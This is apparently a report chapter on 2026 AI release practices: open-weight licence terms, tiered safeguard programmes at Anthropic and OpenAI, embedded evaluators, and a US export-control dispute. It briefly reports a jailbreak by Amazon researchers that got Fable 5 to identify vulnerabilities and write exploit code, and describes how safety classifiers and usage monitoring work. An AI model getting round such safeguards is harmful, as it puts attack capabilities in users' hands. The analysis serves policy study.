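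By mid-August, anyone could download the weights of K3, which Moonshot called its most capable model, and of a model from Alibaba's top line. The forecast of a general retreat from publishing weights had proved wrong within about four months. BestHub's narrower point about licences was more accurate, at least for the largest models, because both releases had conditions that Apache 2.0 does not allow.

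The forecast seems to have been wrong because it assumed that a developer could earn cloud revenue only by keeping its weights private. With a hosting clause, a developer can publish its weights and still ask large resellers for a share of their income. Alibaba's growth target was a good reason to expect new restrictions, but a licence could impose them.

### Muse Spark Open

Meta first released Muse Spark as a closed model. It launched on 8 April 2026 as the model behind the Meta AI assistant, and Meta offered version 1.1 through an API on 9 July. Version 1.2 followed on 5 August, according to Mixpeek. On 10 August Meta said it planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. In an essay that day, Mark Zuckerberg argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and that American developers needed open models to compete with Chinese ones, Fortune (2026) reported.

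Meta released the weights on 15 October as Muse Spark Open, a model with 816 billion parameters. It can run on two Apple Mac Studio desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). It would take four of those computers just to hold K3's files.

Meta describes the Muse Spark Open licence as having "limited commercial terms". *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) reports that developers pay nothing to adapt the model or include it in their own software. A company that sells the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement once its gross revenue passes $20 million over 12 months. Products built on the model must display "Built with Muse Spark Open", whatever their size, and nobody may use the model for military purposes or critical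 infrastructure.

The terms Riley describes are nearly the reverse of the Llama 2 licence, which kept the model from Meta's largest rivals. The new limit applies instead to companies that compete with Meta's API. A social network with a billion users would have needed Meta's permission to use Llama 2 but could build Muse Spark Open into its app for free. A hosting company with 2,000 customers and $25 million in revenue could have sold access to Llama 2 without asking but needs an agreement for Muse Spark Open.

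### The gap between hosted access and the weights

| Model | First hosted or API access | Weights | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 27 July | 11 days |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 3 August | By 12 August | At most 9 days |
| Muse Spark, first version | 8 April | 15 October | 190 days |
| Muse Spark, first API version | 9 July | 15 October | 98 days |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 August | 15 October | 71 days |

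Muse Spark has three rows because the gap depends on what counts as the same model. Counting from April shows how long Meta kept the weights of the Muse Spark line closed. The lag between the hosted product and the weights is better measured from version 1.2, the basis for Muse Spark Open. Meta had already replaced that version with 1.3 on 2 September, so the weights were behind its API from the day they were released.

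These delays resemble the staged release of GPT-2, but the developers had different reasons. OpenAI used the time between stages to study misuse. Moonshot was the only seller of K3 for 11 days, which gave it an obvious but brief commercial benefit. Meta used at least some of its delay for safety. Riley reports that Meta trained the model further so that its safeguards would hold up without the protections of Meta's own services. Because of that training, the downloadable model differs from the hosted one. Mixpeek therefore treats Muse Spark Open as a separate version and states that Meta has not released the API model's weights, while Riley describes the release as open weights for Muse Spark.

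A promised release date also helps customers plan around a delay. On 20 July, K3 was available only through Moonshot, just as Qwen3.7-Max had been available only from Alibaba in May. But a company that needed to keep its data on its own servers could plan to switch to K3 within days, while Alibaba had given no date for releasing Qwen3.7-Max's weights. A scheme based only on current access would put both models in the API category.

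### Where three schemes put the four models

The EU column shows the expected result of the licence check alone, based on the Commission's guidelines.

| | Who needs separate permission | 2023 gradient, after the weights came out | G7 typology | EU licence check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7 | Every commercial user | Downloadable | Weights Available AI | Fails: bars commercial use |
| Kimi K3 | Hosts above $20 million | Downloadable | Weights Available AI | Fails: restricts use by scale |
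| Qwen3.8-Max | Hosts and makers of work assistants above $50 million | Downloadable | Weights Available AI | Fails: restricts use by scale |
| Muse Spark Open | Hosts above $20 million | Downloadable | Weights Available AI | Fails: restricts use by scale |

Each scheme classifies all four models the same way, even though a start-up would need permission to build a paid product on M2.7 but not on the other three. The G7 and the EU both check whether the licence contains a restriction, but neither records how many people it affects.

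A model's level on the gradient depends on whether it is placed by its original release or its current access. Solaiman used the original release, which would put K3 and Qwen3.8-Max at the API level and Muse Spark at the hosted level. Current access puts all three at the downloadable level. If Muse Spark Open counts as a separate model, it would have been downloadable from its first day.

The gradient also doesn't account for licence differences, which determine the other two results. Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.8-Max are both downloadable, but Qwen3.8-27B has an Apache 2.0 licence, so it passes the EU's licence check and counts as "Open Weights AI" under the G7 typology. Qwen3.8-Max fails that check and counts only as "Weights Available AI".

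Moonshot and Meta both call their models "open-weight". This fits the broad usage in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* but not the G7's, which requires an open-source licence. A commenter on K3's page used the term in a similarly narrow sense, objecting that K3 was "not even open weights" because large hosts needed permission. Willison credits Moonshot for at least not calling the licence open source.

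The G7 typology requires a release to be free of charge. K3 is free for a student, but a large host may have to share its revenue with Moonshot. If that counts as a charge, K3 falls outside the typology.

A fully open licence might still not have qualified these models for the EU's exemption, which does not cover models with systemic risk. Training compute is usually estimated at six operations per token for each parameter the model uses on that token. By that estimate, K3 would reach the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ operations after training on about 16 trillion tokens, Qwen3.8-Max after about 17.5 trillion and Muse Spark Open after about 40 trillion. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on about 15 trillion tokens on top of K2's training, so K3 has probably passed the threshold, in which case even Apache 2.0 would not have exempted it.

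### Whether the limits bind anyone

Large companies treat the limits as real. Moonshot is in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about offering K3 on their clouds, and has asked for up to 30% of the resulting revenue, according to Channel Insider's *Moonshot AI Seeks 30% Kimi K3 Revenue Share From US Cloud Giants*, which cites Reuters. At K3's price of $15 per million output tokens, that would be up to $4.50 per million tokens. The companies have not reached an agreement, but they would have little reason to discuss a fee for a file anyone can download if they thought they could ignore the licence. Outlook Business reports that the Chinese firm Chinasoft International already has a revenue-sharing deal.

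Prices are weaker evidence. Seven companies offered K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter on the day the weights came out, and Willison noted that most charged the same as Moonshot. A commenter on the model's page inferred that they all had deals with Moonshot and would not compete much on price, but they may just have copied the public price on the first day. K3 was already expensive for a Chinese model, since GLM-5.2 cost $4.40 per million output tokens and DeepSeek V4 $0.87, according to a July report by Fortune (2026).

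Even when a model's weights are public, what someone may do with it can depend on where they got it, because some hosts pass on terms to their customers. Baseten warns anyone deploying Qwen3.8-Max about the $50 million rule. Databricks offers Kimi models as Moonshot's "proprietary models" and forbids customers to use the models' output to build a competing model. Fortune reported that the start-up Thinking Machines had used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model, Inkling. A Databricks customer who did the same could be in breach of contract if the new model competed with Kimi.

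A private deal can replace a model's public licence terms. The coding company Cursor used a Kimi model to help build its agent Composer 2. According to a commenter in the MiniMax discussion, Cursor ran the model through the hosting company Fireworks, which had its own agreement with Moonshot, so Cursor had to follow Fireworks' terms instead of the public licence. Someone who read only the public licence could therefore wrongly conclude that a product was breaking it.

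All of this evidence concerns companies that a developer can easily find. A host advertises its models by name, and it may also want early access to the developer's next model, which gives it a reason to cooperate whether or not a court would enforce the licence. MiniMax has no obvious way to detect a business that quietly uses M2.7 on its own servers. Even if it detected one, its legal position would be weak if Chae and colleagues are right that copyright probably doesn't protect model weights.

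The limits can still deter people who want to obey them. One user in the MiniMax discussion liked the model and had the hardware to run it, but was considering alternatives because the licence left it unclear whether they were allowed to earn even one cent from the work.

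## One model, several levels of access: Claude Fable and Mythos, and OpenAI's trusted access

A licence on downloadable weights mainly restrains people who are willing to obey it. A provider that keeps the weights on its own servers can instead decide, request by request, who may do what with the model. This is called structured access, after a chapter by Toby Shevlane that Sastry cited in 2021, before it was published.

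Sastry compared the idea to role-based access control in computer security. A payroll clerk and a system administrator use the same company network with different permissions. An AI provider could let the public send text to a model and let approved auditors examine its weights. The provider has to place more trust in people who can reach more of a model's internals, and a mistake does more harm as models become more capable. Sastry also suggested letting researchers submit analyses to run on the provider's computers, as some do with healthcare data, and asked who would audit the auditors.

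By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both offered several levels of access to their best models. The levels mostly concern cybersecurity and biology, where the same answer can help a defender or an attacker.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside partners that could use it, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, to look for weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which the model would cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

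Anthropic restricted the model because it was so good at finding security flaws. It had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Anthropic wanted defenders to fix such flaws before other developers had comparable models. Anthropic also lacked safeguards that could reliably block dangerous uses, and planned to test new ones on a less risky Claude Opus model first.

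In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) wrote that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create buzz, but he thought the caution was justified here. He had better evidence than people had about GPT-2 in 2019. Maintainers of Linux and of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, were already receiving many good security reports written with AI. Willison also found the OpenBSD fix in the project's public records, where the surrounding code was 27 years old. This is strong evidence that AI models could find real flaws, though the maintainers were describing AI tools in general, not Mythos Preview.

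Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called Project Glasswing a departure from how companies had released their leading proprietary models. OpenAI had also limited early access to GPT-3, but Anthropic chose its partners largely by what they had to defend. When it added about 150 organisations in June, it estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the new partners came from more than 15 countries and included power, water and healthcare organisations. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access.

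The first 50 or so partners had by then found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Anthropic also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. The 200 or so participants in the project were at most 0.2% of that number.

### One model under two names

On 9 June, Anthropic launched two products that it describes as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, while Claude Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access.

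Fable 5's main safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that check for potential misuse. They cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train a competing model. If the classifiers flag a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead of Fable 5, and Anthropic tells the user.

Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers cautious, so they also catch some harmless requests. The classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but a security analyst might trigger them far more often than a novelist would.

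Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for Glasswing partners. It also planned a programme for biologists that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones. The launch announcement calls this third version "Fable 5" in one paragraph and "Mythos 5" in others, which is understandable, since it shares some safeguards with each.

Anthropic has since released two more pairs, 5.1 and 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are again the same underlying model. Both start at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so a vetted user doesn't pay extra for the weaker safeguards.

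The boundary between the public and restricted versions has moved. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, people can use Fable 5.1 to search for software vulnerabilities but not to develop exploits (working methods of attack). Anthropic also changed Fable 5's biology safeguards after launch, so they now interrupt harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology 85% less often. People can therefore do more with Fable 5 than they could in June, although its name hasn't changed.

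The safeguards also affect benchmark scores. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. When a safeguard interrupted Fable on a cybersecurity task, Opus 4.8 completed it, so Fable's score partly measures Opus 4.8. The score is a fair estimate of what a customer gets, but it understates what the underlying model can do.

### How users qualify for fewer safeguards

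Security professionals apply for access through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. It had a single level until October 2026, when Anthropic divided it into three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page sets out the terms. The penetration tests mentioned in the table are simulated attacks that a system's owner has authorised.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
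|---|---|---|---|
| Work it covers | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Penetration tests, developing offensive tools | Penetration tests of critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

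Individuals need government photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. A small penetration-testing firm without a standard industry credential must have been a registered business for at least a year, employ two certified testers and show evidence of recent work. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews every organisation in collaboration with the US government. Existing Glasswing partners move into this tier without a new review for the models they already use.

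Approval doesn't automatically cover everyone in an organisation. On most business products, an administrator has to assign it to particular roles or workspaces, so an employee could have different permissions in two workspaces. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit. By default, approval covers only work on the organisation's own systems. A security firm needs separate permission to use the model for clients, and Anthropic doesn't yet approve products that let customers write their own prompts.

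All three tiers include Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. The name "Mythos 5.2" therefore covers versions with different safeguards, depending on the tier. Opus 5.5 has the same tiers but no second name for its less restricted versions. Biology safeguards remain throughout the cybersecurity programme, and researchers who need them lifted apply to a separate Life Sciences Verification Program. Some activities, including extortion and election interference, are prohibited in every tier.

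Some customers benefit from Mythos but cannot prompt it. In August, Anthropic began running its Claude Security scanner on Mythos 5 for business customers, who choose which of their own code to scan and receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much less risky than direct access, because a user who receives only a patch has little chance to steer the model towards an attack. A list of approved Mythos users would omit these customers, even though they get some of the model's most useful results.

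### Access and stored data

Customers also have to accept monitoring. Anthropic keeps prompts and answers from its Fable and Mythos models for at least 30 days by default. Its *Covered Models* page says these policies "follow the model", including when a customer uses the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that an attacker can split a task across several sessions and accounts. A system that checks each request separately and then deletes it could miss the pattern. Stored data also helps Anthropic notice when someone has stolen a customer's login details. The change mattered most to businesses that had arranged for Anthropic to keep no data. It did not affect consumer plans, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

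Many businesses in regulated industries found the rule hard to accept. After working with more than 100 customers, Anthropic designed an alternative in which a customer keeps the records in its own cloud account. Automated systems check them for misuse and send warnings to the customer's staff, without requiring anyone at Anthropic to read the data. This should work well if a thief is using an employee's password, but it is less reassuring if the customer itself is misusing the model.

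Until this system is ready, Anthropic lets some eligible customers use Fable models without data retention, so the rule depends on the customer as well as the model. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was testing a way to detect misuse across related requests without retaining business customers' data. The system would send OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal.

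### OpenAI's levels, from GPT-5.5 to Daybreak

In May 2026, OpenAI offered three levels of access around GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes them as follows:

| Level | Safeguards | Intended work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 by default | Standard | General use, including programming |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber | Fewer refusals for verified defenders | Reviewing code, analysing malware, checking repairs |
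| GPT-5.5-Cyber | The most permissive, with stricter checks on users | Penetration tests and other specialised work |

The first two levels, like Fable and Mythos, are the same model with different safeguards. OpenAI made the third, GPT-5.5-Cyber, by training the model to be more permissive about security tasks. OpenAI did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, and did not expect it to do better on every cybersecurity test. The name mainly indicates how much the model will agree to do, though it sounds like the name of a more skilled model.

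OpenAI now runs its cybersecurity programme under the name Daybreak, with two approval tiers called Blue and Red. Individuals can apply for Blue, but only organisations can apply for Red. OpenAI lists the effect of each tier by model:

| Models | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
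| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

Newer models generally require a higher tier. A Blue user who switches from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Sol goes back to standard safeguards. Knowing that someone has "trusted access" is therefore not enough to tell what they can do.

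Approval alone doesn't turn on the looser safeguards. An administrator has to enable them for a user or project, and even then they apply only to requests made with Daybreak switched on. Daybreak is off by default in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The same model could therefore refuse a person's request with Daybreak off and answer it with Daybreak on.

On Amazon's Bedrock service, OpenAI puts the access tier in the model's identifier, so GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access appears as "gpt-daybreak-blue-5.6-sol". This makes it look like a separate model, although the same level of access is a setting on another platform.

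OpenAI has a separate trusted access programme for life sciences. Applicants must have a verifiable identity and affiliation, and a research purpose that fits their institution's mission.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators need a different kind of access because they judge the model's risks instead of using it for their own work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates leading AI models, worked with Anthropic under three arrangements in 2026.

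In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 through an API on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The tasks were not hard enough to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, so METR also relied on background information and a little extra evidence from Anthropic. For a later review, METR's staff read only Anthropic's internal risk report from August. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that Anthropic made no redactions in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

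On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains the decision. The company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, but evaluators can examine that information and publish their conclusions.

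METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first result of this compromise, examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, so readers know roughly what is missing but still have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

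Apollo Research, another evaluator, argued in September for access equivalent to an employee's. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some serious risks arise while a company is using a model internally, long before there is a final version to test. Other risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Apollo calls an evaluator with employee-level access "embedded", and said it had taken steps towards becoming one.

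Irene Solaiman, who created the 2023 gradient, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter along with access, according to EconoTimes. Another group would have difficulty repeating METR's work because it would need access inside the same company. A scale of access to a model also doesn't fully describe these evaluators' access, because much of what they examine is the company's documents, tools and practices.

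### Why one label per model fails

The next table shows how Anthropic's programmes treat four kinds of work done with the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. "Restricted" means safeguards may block the request or send it to a less capable model. The safeguards can still block approved users' requests by mistake.

| User | Ordinary programming | Malware analysis | Authorised penetration test | Life sciences research |
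|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member of the public | Allowed | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted |
| Defense Access | Allowed | Allowed | Restricted | Restricted |
| Red Team Access | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Restricted |
| Life sciences programme | Allowed | Restricted | Restricted | Allowed |

Access depends on who the user is, what they want to do and which safeguards apply to them. Calling the model "public" is correct for the first column but misleading for most of the others. Calling it "restricted" is also misleading, because anyone with a suitable plan can use the same model for ordinary programming.

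A security practitioner writing for AppSec Santa (2026) encountered this difference with an earlier version of the programme. Anthropic's safeguards interrupted work on a computer worm, but responded differently after the company approved the practitioner's organisation. The practitioner wrote that "nothing about the worm changed" and described two layers of checks: a fast classifier that stops anything resembling a risk, and a slower human decision about whom to trust.

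Existing schemes don't capture most of these differences in access. Solaiman's gradient puts Fable and Mythos at the same levels because people use both through hosted products and APIs. It also distinguishes gated from public access, which separates Fable from Mythos but not the tiers within Mythos. The G7 typology covers neither, since Anthropic hasn't published the weights.

A survey that listed Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 separately would count one underlying model twice. Counting only underlying models would hide the difference between the public product and the one for vetted users. Listing every combination of safeguards could take eight entries for a single model, because there are four levels for cybersecurity (the public one and three tiers) and two for biology.

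### The case for tiers, and the objections

Tiered access lets a developer give defenders a powerful tool without immediately giving it to attackers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation objected to OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 on the grounds that no vendor could patch society against fake news. That objection doesn't apply to software flaws, because vendors can repair them, and many of those vendors were Glasswing partners.

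The 10,000 flaws they found suggest they used the time well, but the figure doesn't show how many they had repaired or how many they would have found with a public model. Anthropic said verifying, disclosing and patching flaws had become the bottleneck. It also expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse, so defenders had limited time to catch up.

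Tiers also help ordinary users, because without the classifiers Anthropic would probably have kept Fable from the public for longer, including from people who only wanted help with programming. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw an approved user's access if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

One objection is that private companies now decide who gets an important defensive tool. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. It also notes that selective access lets both companies make money from models they consider too risky to sell to everyone. A cybersecurity company without access could lose business to a competitor that has it, even if its own staff are better.

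Anthropic has since made the process more predictable by publishing its tiers and the evidence it wants. An October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* page also lists reasons why an organisation might not qualify, such as the risk that a government could compel it to share access, or having mainly military, intelligence or police agencies as customers. OpenAI says that buying its services does not guarantee approval. Published rules are better than private lobbying, but each company still applies its own. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be best suited to run large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing. Such a body could also take over some decisions about access, though it would need the expertise to judge applicants and enough independence to refuse large customers.

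The US government's role in Specialized Access partly addresses the complaint about private power, because it adds a public authority to the decision. But foreign organisations then depend on a government that isn't accountable to them. Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to US organisations, although Anthropic said it was working with the government to expand access.

Access is also unequal within a country. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes running into Anthropic's new safeguards in April while doing security work. Individuals can now apply for Defense Access or Daybreak Blue, which should help many independent researchers. But freelance penetration testers can't apply for either company's higher tier, even if they do the same work as an employee of a large firm. Organisations are easier to verify and hold responsible,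 so the rule has a purpose, but it favours people who work for established firms.

Outsiders also have few ways to check whether the system works. A customer can see that Opus answered a particular request, but not how often the classifiers make the same mistake with other people. A refused applicant can reapply after seven days but can't compare their case with those of approved competitors. Embedded evaluators could examine the relevant records, although METR's published assessments of Anthropic have addressed other risks. To check for unfair treatment, an evaluator would need to see who applied, which tier they requested, how long they waited and why Anthropic refused any of them. The company could publish much of this information as totals without revealing anything about how its models work.

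## When a government decides who gets access: the United States in June 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI normally decide for themselves which customers may use their restricted models. In June 2026 the US government took over part of that decision. It ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of customers.

### From voluntary vetting to a licence requirement

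On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using classified tests of their ability to find and exploit security flaws. A developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom officials would help choose. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), an Associated Press story published by AsiaOne, instead describes the 30 days as coming before public release, which could be much later than the release to trusted partners.

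One section of the order states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing of new models. This did not affect the government's powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, on 9 June. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, puts the time to comply at roughly 90 minutes. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

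On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5, but left the controls on Fable 5 in place. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 is here* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 became generally available on 9 July.

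| From | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | General public | Selected partners | Not released |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers | Not released |
| 26 June | No customers | A small group of US organisations | About 20 customers |
| 1 July | General public | Selected organisations | About 20 customers |
| 9 July | General public | Selected organisations | General public |

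In the last days of June, some organisations could use Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, while nobody could use Fable, the more heavily guarded one. This had some logic, since officials could vet a short list of Mythos users one by one, whereas Fable's safety in public use depended on the safeguards in dispute. But nobody would predict this arrangement from a scale that runs from restricted to public.

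### How using a hosted model became an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, normally controls exports through published rules that list the items needing a licence. It can also send a company a confidential "is-informed" letter, telling it that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation usually involves. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that BIS had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

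A chip physically leaves the country, but Fable's users never received its weights. To treat their access as an export, Commerce had to make three claims:

1. The model is "technology" of a kind that export law covers.
2. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as exporting it to that person's home country, even if both parties are in the United States. Lawyers call this a "deemed export".
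3. Letting someone send prompts to a hosted model releases the model to that person.

The rules already covered deemed exports. Treating the model itself as controlled technology was new, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Earlier controls had covered weights or source code.

The most doubtful claim is that prompting a model releases it. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website, BIS had said that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked it.

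Commerce could reply that access amounts to release because foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares distillation to reconstructing source code from a finished software program, which a skilled person can do with difficulty. Yet the rules don't treat giving a foreign national the finished program as a deemed export.

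Rozenshtein considers a narrower theory that some of a model's answers, such as information needed for a cyberattack, might be controlled technology. This could justify blocking those answers, but to justify banning all foreign use, Commerce would also have to show that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't reliably block them. He calls the government's legal authority plausible but thinks it is far from clear that remote use is an export.

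Lutnick's order relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in particular countries, including China and Russia, but it required a licence for every foreign national. Anthropic therefore needed permission to serve even an office worker in Canada. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

The legal case looks strongest for foreign employees of Anthropic who worked directly with the weights, and weakest for customers, who made up nearly everyone affected. According to S&P Global (2026), BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

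### The dispute over the safeguards

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a prompting method that gets around a model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the administration's account. He said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, which left export controls as a last resort. In his letter, Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He did not explain what those users could do with Fable that they couldn't do with another model.

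Anthropic, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), disputes the danger. It found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its own lightweight Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration. Anthropic has an interest in this result, but an outside expert reached a similar conclusion. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those that other public models, including Chinese ones, already posed, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). On the public evidence, Anthropic has the stronger argument about this jailbreak.

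The pressure led Anthropic to train a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flags more harmless requests during routine programming.

In its statement on 12 June, Anthropic supported giving the government the power to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. It objected that Commerce had followed no such process, and that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases if officials applied the same standard to every company.

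OpenAI received a request instead of an order. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, the company had shown officials the model's capabilities, and it agreed to begin with a limited preview because it thought this was the best route to a general release within weeks. OpenAI wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, companies and cyber defenders who needed them.

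Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the preview. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that officials approved access customer by customer. If OpenAI only told officials who was taking part, the preview was an ordinary gated release with some reporting to the government, but if officials approved each customer, they had a veto. Either way, OpenAI had a reason to cooperate, since Commerce had forced a competitor's models offline two weeks earlier.

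Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, objected that the administration was deciding "company by company" who got new models, without a law or oversight. Her criticism applies to both releases, even though only Anthropic was under a legal order.

### Nationality as a condition of access

The June order restricted access by citizenship and residence, whereas Anthropic's own tiers depend mainly on a user's work and organisation. For example, the order prohibited Anthropic from serving a German engineer working in Boston on a temporary visa, but not an American colleague in the same office. In practice neither could use Fable, because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart. A record of who had legal permission in mid-June would therefore differ from a record of who had access.

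A nationality rule also affects people who have no account with the developer. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that a company's internal tools may send requests to a controlled model automatically. If a foreign employee used such a tool, the company might need a licence even if the employee had never logged in to Claude. The firm advises companies to identify which staff can reach a model indirectly.

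### Which schemes record who decides

The main release schemes have no separate entry for who decides on access, and most record revocability only indirectly, if at all.

| Scheme | Whether someone can revoke access | Who decides on access |
|---|---|---|
| Solaiman's 2023 gradient | Implied by the level | No entry |
| The *International AI Safety Report* table | Implied by the row | No entry |
| Kapoor and colleagues' two categories | Stated: nobody can rescind access to open models | Developer assumed |
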